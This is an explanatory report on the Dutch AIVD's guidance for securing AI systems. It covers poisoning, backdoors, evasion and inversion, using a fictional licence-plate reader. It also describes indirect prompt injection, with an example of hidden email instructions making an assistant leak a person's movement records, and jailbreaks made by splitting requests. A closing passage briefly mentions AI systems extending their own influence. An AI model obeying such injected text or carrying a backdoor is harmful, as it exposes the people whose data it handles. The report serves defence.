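# The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, and its guidance on securing AI systems

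## What the AIVD is and why it advises on AI security

The General Intelligence and Security Service (Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, AIVD) is the civilian intelligence service of the Netherlands. It investigates terrorism, extremism and foreign espionage, gathers intelligence abroad, screens people for sensitive jobs, and advises government and business on how to protect themselves. Its advice has covered artificial intelligence since February 2023, when it published the brochure *AI-systemen* (in English, *AI systems: develop them securely*). The brochure describes five kinds of attack on AI systems and five principles for defending them.

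### The service and its minister

The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 (Wiv 2017) gives the service six tasks, which the AIVD (2026) lists in its annual report for 2025 as (a) investigating people and organisations that pose a threat, (b) security screening, (c) promoting security measures, (d) foreign intelligence, (e) threat and risk analyses, and (f) checking its own records on particular people or organisations. The advice on AI falls under (c). The AIVD's English-language web page *Tasks and areas of interest* describes this task more narrowly, as "promoting the security of vital sectors", which would cover a power grid but not an ordinary software company. The brochure is meant for a wider readership, including central government, the vital sectors and business generally.

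The Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations is responsible for the AIVD. Heerma (2026), the minister, sent the annual report to parliament on 23 April 2026, because the Wiv 2017 requires the service to report publicly on its year. The director-general, now Simone Smit, takes decisions in the minister's name under a mandate decree (AIVD, 2024). The ministers of the Interior, Defence and General Affairs (the prime minister's department) jointly decide which countries and themes the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, investigate. They set these out in a secret order, and the current one runs to the end of 2026. An independent committee, the CTIVD, reviews whether both services act lawfully.

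The AIVD has more than 2,800 staff but cannot arrest anyone. It says its role in national security is to identify threats and advise others, who then mainly decide for themselves how to respond. It usually does this through an *ambtsbericht*, an official report on which another body can act. The service issued 93 of these in 2025, 20 more than in 2024, and at least eleven of them concerned jihadist violence and allowed the police to make arrests. The AIVD's work therefore ordinarily ends in advice to others, which makes its advice on AI less unusual than it may seem.

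### Why one service does both

The AIVD bases its reasoning on what it calls a threat triangle, in which the importance of a threat depends on the interests it could damage and the resilience of whoever holds those interests. The service can therefore reduce harm either by stopping the attacker or by making the target more resilient. Intelligence helps with resilience because it shows which methods attackers actually use.

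The AIVD's annual report describes two cases of conventional cyberattacks in which the service saw something most defenders could not and based its advice on it. A Chinese group called SALT TYPHOON spent almost two years undetected inside telecom networks. In the summer of 2025 the AIVD, the MIVD and services from many other countries published a joint advisory on the group, partly to reach companies they had no contact with. The AIVD also found spyware called FlowCloud on the mobile devices of people who had travelled to China for work, and then published advice on taking devices there.

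There is no published case of this kind for AI. The examples in the 2023 brochure are hypothetical, such as a criminal gang that tampers with a licence-plate reader so that it ignores the gang's cars. The AIVD may well know of real attacks by states on AI models, but the brochure describes none, so readers have to trust that secret intelligence informed the advice.

### The NBV

The AIVD's Nationaal Bureau voor Verbindingsbeveiliging (NBV) wrote the brochure. On its English page about the brochure, the AIVD calls the bureau the National Communications Security Agency (NCSA). The bureau's older work is protecting state secrets in transit, largely with cryptography. According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, the bureau dates from 1960 and joined the AIVD's predecessor in 1999.

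In the brochure, the NBV describes itself as part of the AIVD's resilience unit (Unit Weerbaarheid). Its purpose is to keep the Netherlands digitally safe from states and other "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with the skill and patience to stay inside a network for months. It calls itself unique because it combines specialist security knowledge with the AIVD's intelligence position. In another brochure, on defending networks, the AIVD explains that the NBV uses its insight into how state attackers work to judge which countermeasures are effective.

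Because the bureau focuses on hostile states, its advice is likely to cover threats such as a hidden flaw in a downloaded model, which few ordinary criminals would bother to plant. It has less reason to cover a customer who talks a chatbot into an unauthorised discount.

It is less clear where the bureau sits in the organisation. The Ministerie van BZK's *Organisatiebesluit Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst 2023* (2023), an Interior ministry decree from the same month as the brochure, puts the NBV under the Operations directorate and does not mention a resilience unit. The decree applies retroactively from January 2020, so it may partly record an older arrangement. Crypto Museum dates the bureau's move into the resilience unit to 2023 and places that unit on the intelligence side of the organisation. The resilience chapter of the AIVD's report for 2025 does not mention the NBV by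 name.

Housing defenders in Operations is awkward because that directorate carries out the service's operational work for intelligence investigations, and an intelligence service can exploit the same weaknesses that a defender would want to fix. Neither the decree nor the brochure explains how the AIVD settles such conflicts. This is a small concern for the AI brochure, since the attacks it describes were already known from open research. The question would matter more for an undisclosed flaw in a widely used product.

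### What is public about its AI expertise

The brochure ends with a telephone number and a mailbox under the name "nbv-ai", so in 2023 the bureau expected questions about AI and had a contact point for them. It based the five principles on its own knowledge and experience and on information from partners. It names two of these partners: TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and the British National Cyber Security Centre, whose principles for the security of machine learning it cites in a footnote.

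The AIVD then wrote a blog post on AI with two other Dutch bodies, the NCSC-NL and the RDI, in June 2023. In September 2024, the AIVD and RDI published *Generatieve AI*, a brochure on how generative AI affects cybersecurity, and promised factsheets to follow. Neither brochure names an author, gives the size of the team or reports a test that the service ran on a model. They show a group that follows the field and can organise it for non-specialists. That group could equally be a large secret laboratory or a handful of well-read people, so the advice is best judged on its content.

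### Who does what in The Hague

The AIVD is one of several bodies with a hand in digital security, and their initials are easy to mix up.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| AIVD | Civilian intelligence and security service under the Interior minister; advises on threats from states through the NBV |
| MIVD | Military intelligence and security service under the Defence minister; protects the armed forces and their information |
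| NCSC-NL | National Cyber Security Centre, under the Ministry of Justice and Security; registers organisations under the cybersecurity law and receives their incident reports |
| NCTV | National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, under the same ministry; coordinates policy and publishes the yearly cybersecurity assessment |
| CIO Rijk | Central government's chief information office, concerned with the state's own IT |
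| RDI | Digital infrastructure inspectorate; supervises companies in its sector |

The two intelligence services overlap most. They investigate Russia and China together and share a unit for security screening. In 2025 they also merged their industrial security departments, which check companies that carry out sensitive government contracts. Security Delta's *Dutch National Coordinator of Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV)* describes the NCTV, by contrast, as the single organisation in central government for counterterrorism, cyber security, national security and crisis management. It uses the AIVD's threat assessments when deciding on protection for politicians and others at risk.

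The division of work between the AIVD and the NCSC-NL is looser than the table suggests, because both publish security advice. Before the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, they jointly issued ten advisories on techniques that state attackers often use. The NBV's brochure lists the MIVD, NCTV, NCSC-NL and CIO Rijk as its close partners. In September 2026, those four signed a warning about AI and cyberattacks with the AIVD, the police and the public prosecution service, but without the RDI. NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats* announced the warning.

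### Who can enforce

The AIVD's guidance on AI is voluntary. In the 2024 brochure, the AIVD and the RDI "urgently" recommend their approach and state that they are advising as a source of knowledge and expertise.

The AIVD's binding powers concern secrets and the people who handle them. The service must approve an information security product before anyone may use it for confidential information. It also supervises how the Dutch government protects EU, NATO and European Space Agency classified information. The 2023 decree assigns this role to the NBV, along with the approval of cryptography for EU use. Together with the MIVD, the AIVD can also keep a person out of a sensitive post, and their joint screening unit made 1,958 negative decisions in 2025. Several of these powers could apply to a company that builds an AI tool for the defence ministry, but probably none would apply to a hospital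 with a model that reads X-rays.

The hospital does have to take into account the Cyberbeveiligingswet, the Dutch cybersecurity act. The Senate approved it on 7 July 2026, as Security Management's *Eerste Kamer stemt in met Cyberbeveiligingswet (Cbw)* (2026) reported, and it took effect on 15 August. The act implements the EU's NIS2 directive on network security. It applies to essential and important services in 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water, healthcare and transport, according to NL Digital Government, the government's site on its digital policy. It covers more than 8,000 organisations, including ministries and municipalities.

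*The Cybersecurity Act*, guidance from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), explains the duties. An organisation must register with the NCSC-NL, identify the risks to its business and take measures against them, including risks from its suppliers' security. If something such as a cyberattack stops the activities that the act covers, the organisation must tell the NCSC-NL within 24 hours. These duties apply whatever technology the organisation uses. But a hospital that depends on a bought-in diagnostic model could hardly assess its risks and suppliers properly without considering the model. It can use the AIVD's principles for that part of the assessment, though it is free to choose another method.

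Supervisors for each sector enforce the act. Clyde & Co's *Dutch Cybersecurity Act enters into force on 15 August 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions the financial markets authority (AFM), the central bank (DNB) and the RDI. The RDI, which wrote advice on generative AI with the AIVD, can also hold digital infrastructure companies to the law. The AIVD has no supervisory role under the act.

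While the act was still a bill, the Raad van State (2025), the council that advises the government on legislation, asked for more clarity about which public bodies were exempt because of their work on national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. It also asked whether supervision of the government sector would be independent enough.

### The joint international guidance

Cybersecurity agencies often publish AI guidance together, but the Dutch do not always take part. When they do, it matters which Dutch body signed.

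The best-known document on securing AI systems is the UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023, nine months after the AIVD's brochure. The British centre published it with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and bodies from 16 other countries, including Germany, France, Estonia, Chile and Nigeria. No Dutch body signed it, including the AIVD and the NCSC-NL. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They put the main responsibility on the provider of an AI component, on the grounds that users further along seldom have the visibility or expertise to assess the risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its users what they are accepting. Developers who import someone else's model should treat it as untrusted code, scan it and run it in isolation.

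Both Dutch bodies, the AIVD and NCSC-NL, signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published with partners from 18 other countries for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Netherlands is the only country with two agencies listed. This time no American agency signed.

The French-led analysis sorts attacks on AI into poisoning, extraction and evasion, while the AIVD's 2023 brochure has five categories. The bigger difference is that the French-led analysis covers the whole system around the model. It describes indirect prompt injection, for example, which the brochure does not cover. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will later read, so that the model leaks information or carries out commands. ANSSI and its partners advise organisations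 to limit how much an AI system may do on its own according to the risk, to check that each of its connections to other systems is necessary, and to be able to carry on without the system.

The AIVD and the NCSC-NL signed the analysis, which builds explicitly on the November 2023 guidelines, although they did not sign the guidelines themselves. The analysis also lists the AIVD's brochure among its references. Both international documents are provided "as is", with a disclaimer of liability, and neither binds Dutch organisations.

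## How to secure an AI system by the AIVD's guidance

The AIVD wrote its 2023 brochure to get an organisation's AI experts and cybersecurity experts talking to each other. A data scientist may never have considered who could tamper with the training data, and a security specialist may not know that a sticker can fool a camera's image recognition. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a French white paper from Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, also treats both kinds of expert as necessary.

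### Start with the damage

The two groups first need to work out what would happen if the model worked badly or someone stole it. The organisation then uses this to decide how much risk to accept and where it needs strict measures. The AIVD gives no scale or threshold for this, so a concrete case helps.

Suppose a city buys a licence-plate recognition model. Cameras on the approach roads photograph 50,000 cars a day, the model reads the plates, and software compares them with a police list of wanted vehicles. (The city and all its figures are fictional, though the AIVD also uses a plate reader as an example.) The model misreads 2% of the plates, mostly because of dirt and rain. The city can accept these errors because nobody chooses which cars the model misses.

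The city cannot accept a gang choosing which cars the model fails on. If the model failed on three more cars a day, all belonging to the gang, the error rate would rise from 2% to 2.006%, and no accuracy report would show it. The city is less worried about theft, although the gang could practise on a stolen copy of the model. It therefore reserves its strictest measures for hidden behaviour in the model.

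The AIVD deliberately offers no checklist for the rest of the work. It argues that no list of measures would keep every organisation safe, and that people who complete one may think their security work is done, while attackers keep developing new methods. It compares its principles to those that programmers follow when writing secure code.

A good checklist would also have been hard to write in 2023. Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues (2023) compiled an overview of attacks for the TNO white paper *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain*, but struggled to do the same for defences because the publications on them were often inconclusive or used different terms.

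The drawback is that the principles don't define what counts as failing, so an organisation that held one meeting and one that tested its model for six months can both claim to have followed them. The city would benefit from recording, for each principle, what it checked, what it found and which risks it accepted.

### The five attacks

The AIVD sorts attacks on AI systems into five categories, which differ in what the attacker must be able to reach.

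| Attack | Access the attacker needs | When it strikes | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Write access to some of the training data, or to the algorithm or model | Mostly during training | The reliability of the model's output |
| Input (evasion) | The ability to show the model an input | In use | The decision on that input; the model itself stays the same |
| Backdoor | Access to the place where someone builds the model, or control of a supplier | Planted before use, active when the chosen feature appears | Decisions on inputs with that feature |
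| Reverse engineering and inversion | Usually many queries and their answers | In use | Trade secrets and training data; a copy also helps to prepare other attacks |
| Inference | Queries and answers, preferably with confidence scores | In use | The privacy of people in the training data |

Write access to training data is easier to get than it sounds. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia, an American national laboratory, point out that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they use public or commercial datasets. An attacker can tamper with such a dataset before the victim downloads it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that share a hidden trigger, and the model learns to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Smith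 and Ingram cite research in which changing the labels alone was enough to plant a backdoor.

Evasion has a compact mathematical form. Let f be the model, x an input that it classifies correctly, and d a change to that input. The attack succeeds if

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would still give both inputs the same label. Without that limit, swapping one licence plate for another would count as an attack on the model.

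Such changes exist because a model in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and a correctly classified input can lie very close to a border. An attacker who knows the model's inner workings can calculate which way the border lies, and one who can only send queries can estimate it from the answers. The size of a change depends on how one measures it. A sticky note on a traffic sign, the AIVD's example, changes a few pixels a lot, while faint noise changes all of them a little, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

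The AIVD's last two categories overlap. Membership inference is used to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data, so a high score is a clue that the record was included. The harm depends on the dataset. Brink and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises medical conditions, whose training data may contain information about real patients.

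Reconstruction recovers the data itself. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that rebuilt recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. The AIVD puts this under inversion, but its section on inference also includes a form of reconstruction, in which an attacker who knows someone's name and address recovers their bank account or citizen service number. The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because hiding confidence scores makes membership harder to infer but will not stop a language model from printing an account number it has memorised.

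### The five principles at work

The five principles do not match the five attacks one to one. The AIVD intends them to supplement ordinary network and software security, which should come first. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have access to a system often find it more practical to tamper with the AI component than to calculate adversarial inputs. The city should therefore know who can replace the model file on its server before it worries about specially printed plates.

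The first principle, *ensure the quality of your dataset*, involves checking where the data came from, whether anyone has tampered with them and whether some items harm the model's performance. The city did not train the model, so it has to ask the supplier about these points. The AIVD also lists three technical measures under this principle without explaining them.

Data transformations alter images before the model processes them, for example by compressing or slightly blurring them. This can destroy a finely tuned manipulation. It also removes detail, which is a problem when the model has to distinguish an 8 from a B. An attacker who knows the transformation can design a manipulation that survives it.

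Gradient shaping acts on the training process, although the AIVD lists it as a way of processing data. A model learns through many small corrections, and the gradient gives the direction and size of the correction for each example. To shape gradients, developers usually cap that size and add random noise. If the cap is C and the model averages over n examples at a time, k poisoned examples can contribute at most kC/n to the average. This makes poisoning harder, though an attacker's influence can still build up over many rounds. The model also loses some accuracy, often on rare but genuine examples such as foreign plates.

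NULL labelling adds an answer, "none of these", and trains the model to choose it for input that looks manipulated. This defends against evasion but causes false alarms. If the model rejected 1% of the city's photographs, someone would have to look at 500 a day. The city could not skip that work, because a gang that wants its plates to go unread would succeed with an unchecked "none of these" as well as with a wrong reading.

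The second principle, *consider validation of your data*, concerns data from outside. The AIVD advises organisations to find out how a dataset came about, to avoid depending on a single source and to keep monitoring, since a provider might change the labels later. It also suggests spot checks of external data and models, but these are weaker than they look. Suppose someone has poisoned 0.1% of the supplier's training images and the city inspects a random sample of 500. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is

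1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned images they see, the chance of catching one falls to about 22%. The city would need to sample about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one that is poisoned.

Attackers may need to poison far less than 0.1% of the data. In 2025 slides for NIST, the American standards institute, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures in generative AI. At that rate, a sample of 500 images would contain a poisoned one about one time in 200, and the city would have to check roughly 300,000 images for a 95% chance of finding one. The figure may not apply to a plate reader. Even so, spot checks will mostly catch sloppy suppliers, and the city learns more about deliberate poisoning by asking who was able to change the data.

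The principle that matters most to a buyer is *Take supply chain security into account*. The AIVD says there is a real chance that a ready-made model contains a backdoor. It says a well-made backdoor is very hard or perhaps impossible to find, and that some backdoors survive retraining. In the same month, Brink and colleagues wrote that backdoors were still mainly theoretical, although they cited research showing that undetectable ones were possible under certain conditions.

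Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in early 2024, and that similar ones were still appearing in early 2025. The files contained ordinary malware and used a format called Pickle, which can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Such malware is much easier to guard against than a backdoor that a model has learned. Smith and Ingram advise organisations to switch on safe loading, test models in isolation first and verify checksums or digital signatures.

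A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The city can use it to confirm that it received the file the supplier published. But if the supplier's own model had a backdoor, the checksum would still match. Smith and Ingram also recommend specialised tools that look for backdoors, but a scan that finds nothing does not prove that a model has no backdoor. The AIVD's pessimism still seems justified.

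As a fallback, the AIVD advises using trusted suppliers where possible. This helps, but trusted suppliers also rely on other suppliers. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Some installations fetched the attacker's version, which collected user names and files. The city's contract should therefore cover both the model and the software around it.

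An organisation should also test the exact version of the model it will use. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on a small device such as a roadside camera, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which compression triggered hidden behaviour. A model that behaved well in the supplier's demonstration could therefore misbehave once it is compressed and installed on the roadside.

If the city can afford it, a second model from an unrelated supplier would be a better safeguard than any inspection. Both models would read every plate, and an operator would check any plate the models read differently. The same hidden trigger is unlikely to work on both, unless the suppliers started from the same base model or data.

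For the fourth principle, *make your model robust against attacks*, the AIVD suggests adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples, with the right answers, to the training data. Brink and colleagues report that TNO improved a detector of malicious internet domains by adding malicious samples. But a detector trained on one type of malicious domain generally did worse on others, and nobody had yet developed a method for choosing the samples. Adversarial training also takes extra computing power and often reduces accuracy on normal input. The city probably cannot do it without the supplier, but it can ask which attacks the supplier trained the model against.

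Rate limiting restricts how often someone can use a model, which slows down anyone trying to copy it. Suppose the supplier also lets customers send photographs to the model over the internet, and copying it takes 100,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, a thief would need 100 days with one account but only 10 days with ten. So the supplier also has to watch for accounts that behave alike and make new ones hard to open. The limit would not work for the cameras, which need 50,000 readings a day, and it would not stop a gang that had perfected a plate elsewhere and needed to drive past only once.

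The AIVD also recommends red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker. Brink and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge, from a "black box", where the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, to a "transparent box", where the attacker knows the model, the data and the defences. At least one exercise should use a transparent box, because a defence that depends on secrecy may not work for long. The team should also drive real cars past real cameras, since, as Smith and Ingram note, attacks from academic papers may fail in practice. Red teaming requires scarce skills, and a team that finds no weaknesses has not shown that none exist, because it is very unlikely to guess a trigger that only the gang knows.

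The last principle is *make sure your model is auditable*. The AIVD asks whether an image model recognises horses or has picked up on an inconspicuous watermark in the photographs. Explainability tools can help to answer that, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most affected the result. If they showed that the city's model relied on the frame around the plate instead of the characters, the engineers could write a test for that fault. These tools work better on simple models, which may be less accurate. The tools also explain only the inputs that someone examines, so a backdoor can stay hidden until a car with the trigger drives past. To investigate afterwards, the city would have to keep photographs and results, which creates a privacy risk.

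### Language models and agents

Most of the examples in the 2023 brochure are systems that sort or recognise things, so its guidance fits a plate reader well, a chatbot less well, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks using other software) worse still. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers, under generative AI, direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. The AIVD's five categories have no clear place for any of these.

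The mathematics above does not suit prompt injection, even if it is classed as an input attack. The attacker does not need a small change that people would overlook, and can write a full page of instructions in plain language. The attack works because the model follows commands in text that it should only read. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data through the documents the system consulted.

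The five principles offer only partial protection. Rate limiting achieves little when one message is enough, and nobody can validate every web page or email that an assistant will read. Adversarial training and red teaming help, but attackers can rephrase an instruction in many ways. Smith and Ingram recommend input checks, monitoring and limiting all automation in agentic systems. Limiting automation is the most dependable of these measures because it still works after an attack on the model succeeds. The 2023 brochure has no principle about what a model may do.

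In September 2024, the AIVD and the RDI produced the brochure *Generatieve AI: een transformatieve impact op cybersecurity*. Computable reported on it on 18 October in *AIVD en RDI presenteren model voor risicoanalyse gen ai* (2024). The financial regulator AFM uses the English title *Generative AI: a transformative impact on cybersecurity* in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions*.

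The "model" in Computable's headline is a square with four parts: attacks on generative AI, attacks using it, defending it, and using it for defence. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA use much the same division for AI in general. It is a reasonable way to check that a risk analysis has not left out a whole subject, such as attackers' use of AI, but it is not a guide to which measures to take.

The brochure is more useful on autonomy. The AIVD and RDI describe two abilities, splitting an assignment into smaller tasks and handling different kinds of task in one system. They expect systems to combine the two, and warn that this makes unexpected and unwanted behaviour more likely. They therefore advise organisations to think carefully about a system's "mandate", meaning what they use it for and what it may do. They also include the data and tools that the system uses among the things to protect,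 whereas the 2023 brochure did not include tools.

If the city added an assistant that could search the plate records and answer drivers' emails, someone could send it an email with hidden instructions to look up another person's car and reply with a list of its movements. The city could use the mandate question to set sensible limits. The assistant could see only the record that belongs to the complaint, and it could draft a reply but not send it. A member of staff would then read each draft, which takes time and removes some of the reason for buying the assistant.

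The AIVD and RDI do not work through a case like this or name prompt injection. However, in answers to parliament in 2026, reproduced on the website 1848, the Dutch government warned that assistants with broad access to apps and information could lead to hijacked accounts, hacks and data leaks.

The AIVD's English news page, which runs to October 2026, lists none of the promised factsheets and no other guidance on securing AI systems since the 2023 brochure. An organisation that wants to deploy an agent will get more practical help from the French-led analysis that the AIVD signed in 2025, which does address prompt injection.

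## What the AIVD says AI changes about threats to the Netherlands

An organisation that secures its own AI model can still face attackers who use AI against its other systems. In December 2024 the AIVD could not clearly see AI's effect on cyberattacks, but by September 2026 it was urging senior leaders to act at once.

### The December 2024 analysis

The earlier view comes from the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV's *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), which the justice ministry sent to parliament on 9 December 2024 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2024). The three organisations judged that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. Because the harm depends on who uses AI and why, they did not consider it a danger in itself. The same chatbot can be used to summarise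 a long report or to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware.

To organise the analysis, they went through the six interests that the Dutch government uses to decide whether something affects national security.

| Interest | What the analysis found |
|---|---|
| Territorial security, including digital networks | States already build AI into weapons and military planning; hackers can use language models |
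| Physical security | No substantial threat yet; robots, self-driving cars or help with biological weapons could change that |
| Economic security | Growing dependence on foreign technology companies and on the states that can compel them |
| Ecological security | No known malicious use, though AI consumes a lot of power and cooling water |
| Social and political stability | States, terrorists and criminals already generate disinformation or propaganda |
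| International legal order | The race between the United States and China gives both a reason to acquire knowledge and deny it to others |

The six interests extend the analysis beyond hacking, but according to an appendix, the services did not establish how large a threat AI is. A security manager can learn from the analysis where AI matters, but not whether to spend more on defending against AI-written phishing than on protecting against dishonest staff.

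The services described three ways hackers could use language models: to find and research targets, to write convincing phishing emails in languages they do not speak, and to get help with writing malware or carrying out an attack. For the first use, the services cited researchers who had used ChatGPT to quickly gather information about a bank's IT systems. Much of this kind of information is public, so the model mainly saved time. The gain could be larger with malware, because a model might help someone do what they otherwise could not. Attackers had already got round the safeguards in commercial models by splitting a forbidden request into separate steps. Criminals were also offering models of their own, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT.

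Even so, the services wrote that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not clearly visible. The three uses they describe are therefore more about what hackers could do than what Dutch investigators had seen them do. The services have seen AI used for disinformation, though. In July 2024, the AIVD, the MIVD and the police helped disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on the social network X. The services thought AI had probably increased the volume and reach of extremist propaganda, but questioned whether this would lead more people to radicalise or commit violence.

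The services are less careful about human extinction. They write in the introduction that AI will "certainly" not mean the end of humanity. In the closing chapter, they acknowledge that some experts fear AI could take control, either because people hand over more and more decisions or because systems try to extend their own influence. They consider the chance that this will ever affect national security very small but do not rule it out, and they mention recent research in which advanced models could carry out some of the relevant tasks. The closing chapter's judgement is more defensible, because if the services cannot rule out a loss of control, they have no basis for being certain about how it would end.

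### AI in the annual reports

The AIVD's annual reports show when it began to include AI in its descriptions of actual attackers. The report for 2023 (AIVD, 2024) had chapters on espionage and cyber threats but none on AI. The AIVD's main worry about technology was China, and it wrote that it would have to intensify its investigations to protect the Netherlands properly.

In its report for 2024, the AIVD lists AI with robotics, quantum technology, agricultural technology and drug development as fields in which China seeks a leading role. In the chapter on cyber threats, it explains the growth in state hacking without mentioning AI. It writes that countries can buy advanced spyware, many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired, and China hands part of the work to commercial IT companies. This fits the AI analysis published about four months earlier, which found that AI's effect on attacks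 was hard to see.

The report for 2025 is the first of the three to say clearly that a hostile state's hackers use AI. The AIVD and the MIVD observe that Russian hackers are becoming more capable and can attack at a high pace, partly because they can automate some of the work, including with AI. The services don't tie this claim to a specific victim or technique. They name LAUNDRY BEAR, a Russian group that stole the work contact details of Dutch police staff, but don't link the group to AI.

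Most of that report's other statements about AI describe what it makes possible. People with limited technical knowledge can use it to automate a growing share of an attack, and it greatly speeds up the development of new methods. AI "can" also help Russia improve the quality and increase the volume of its disinformation, a surprisingly cautious claim given that the AIVD had helped disrupt an AI-assisted Russian campaign the year before.

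Some of the attacks described in the report may not involve AI. Attackers have long used ordinary software to search for weaknesses automatically, so more automation does not have to mean more AI. In 2025, state hackers posed as a support chatbot for Signal or WhatsApp to get people's login codes. A person can do that with a copied logo and a script, and the AIVD describes it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people.

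### Espionage against AI and chip technology

The oldest of these warnings is about China's interest in Dutch technology. In April 2023, the AIVD's then director-general, Erik Akerboom, told the Associated Press (2023) that China tries to steal this technology "every day". AI makes the threat more pressing because China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American export restrictions make it harder for China to get the advanced chips it needs to train large models. The Netherlands is an obvious target because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

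The AIVD says Chinese organisations can legally buy or invest in high-tech companies, or fund students and researchers who pick up sensitive knowledge at Western institutions. It also describes covert methods, such as hacking a company or recruiting its employees. Security Management's *Dreigingen tegen Nederland urgenter in een wereld van grote onveiligheid*, an article on the 2023 annual report, adds insiders, covert investments and illegal exports. Chinese law also allows the state to compel citizens to cooperate, even abroad, so a researcher who joined a Dutch laboratory in good faith could come under pressure later.

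The AIVD observes that states turn more to covert methods as the Netherlands and the EU get better at preventing unwanted but legal acquisitions. If the government blocks the takeover of a chip company, the company should therefore expect more interest from foreign states in its staff and its network.

Like China, Russia tries to obtain Dutch technology in secret, and its intelligence officers sometimes pose as scientists or journalists. North Korea hacks to obtain advanced technology and scientific information as well as money. In its work against weapons of mass destruction, the AIVD found that Russia and Iran were obtaining goods through the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China. A supplier of chip equipment could similarly receive an order from a country that raises less suspicion than the real buyer's.

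The best-documented case of Chinese espionage in these reports has little to do with AI. In 2024, the AIVD and the MIVD disclosed that they had found Chinese malware on a Dutch defence network. For the first time, they directly and publicly blamed the Chinese state for a cyberattack on such a network. The AIVD presents both the discovery and the accusation as joint work with the MIVD. The services said the attack showed an intention to spy on the Dutch government and political targets. The case is good evidence that China hacks Dutch networks, but not that it has stolen AI models or chip designs.

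The China chapters for 2024 and 2025 do not name a company that lost such technology, and victims have their own reasons to keep quiet. The AIVD says its 2025 investigations gave it insight into hidden investments, evasion of export restrictions and theft of trade secrets through espionage. It also says that it and the MIVD stopped several attempts to acquire knowledge or technology, but not how many of these attempts concerned AI or chips.

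The AIVD notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI program, could match the most advanced Western programs despite running on less advanced chips. The service does not suggest that DeepSeek relied on stolen technology. China can evidently make progress in AI without stealing all the technology it uses, but it still lags in making the most advanced chips, which gives it a continuing reason to target companies that know how to make them.

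### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, the AIVD and six other Dutch organisations issued *AI versnelt de dreiging* ("AI is accelerating the threat"), a three-page warning. They expect AI to make cyberattacks larger, more complex and more frequent. According to NCSC-NL, attackers do not need the most advanced "frontier" models, because they can already carry out attacks with models that are easy to obtain. Restricting access to the newest models would therefore not remove the threat, and even organisations of no interest to a foreign state have reason to prepare.

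The seven organisations ask leaders to get the basics in order, check whether their level of security is still appropriate, and take AI signals seriously. They address leaders because they see cybersecurity as a matter for the whole organisation, one that depends on money and priorities as well as technology. AI most affects whether the level of security is still appropriate. Suppose a company decided in 2023 that it could take a month to install security updates. If attackers now need only days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, that decision is out of date even though nothing in the company has changed.

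The statement is partly a forecast. Marc Kuipers, the head of the NCTV, said the organisations did not want to wait until they saw the consequences "on a large scale". NCSC-NL says AI is already finding and exploiting vulnerabilities ever more quickly, but its announcement includes no incident or measurement to support this. The Dutch Cyber Security Council had already told the government in March that the country was not sufficiently prepared for AI-driven attacks, according to the HSD Foundation's *Dutch Cyber Security Council Calls for Investment in AI and Cybersecurity Resilience* (2026).

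Nieuws.nl's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026) quotes the AIVD's head, Simone Smit, as saying that the service increasingly sees AI as "perhaps even" a threat in its own right. Smit was speaking in October on a podcast by Clingendael, a Dutch think tank. Her statement seems to go further than the AIVD did in 2024, when it said that the technology itself was not a threat.

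Despite the dramatic headline, Smit may have meant that a country could suffer harm because it depends on foreign AI, even if nobody uses AI to hack it. Just before this remark, Smit said that states were using AI as a geopolitical instrument, which fits a warning in the 2025 annual report that countries can put pressure on others by restricting access to technology. Smit could also have meant that AI systems might cause harm on their own, which would be a much bigger change from 2024. The first reading seems more likely, but the published quotation includes no evidence for either. It would be a mistake to cite it as an official finding that AI systems are escaping human control.

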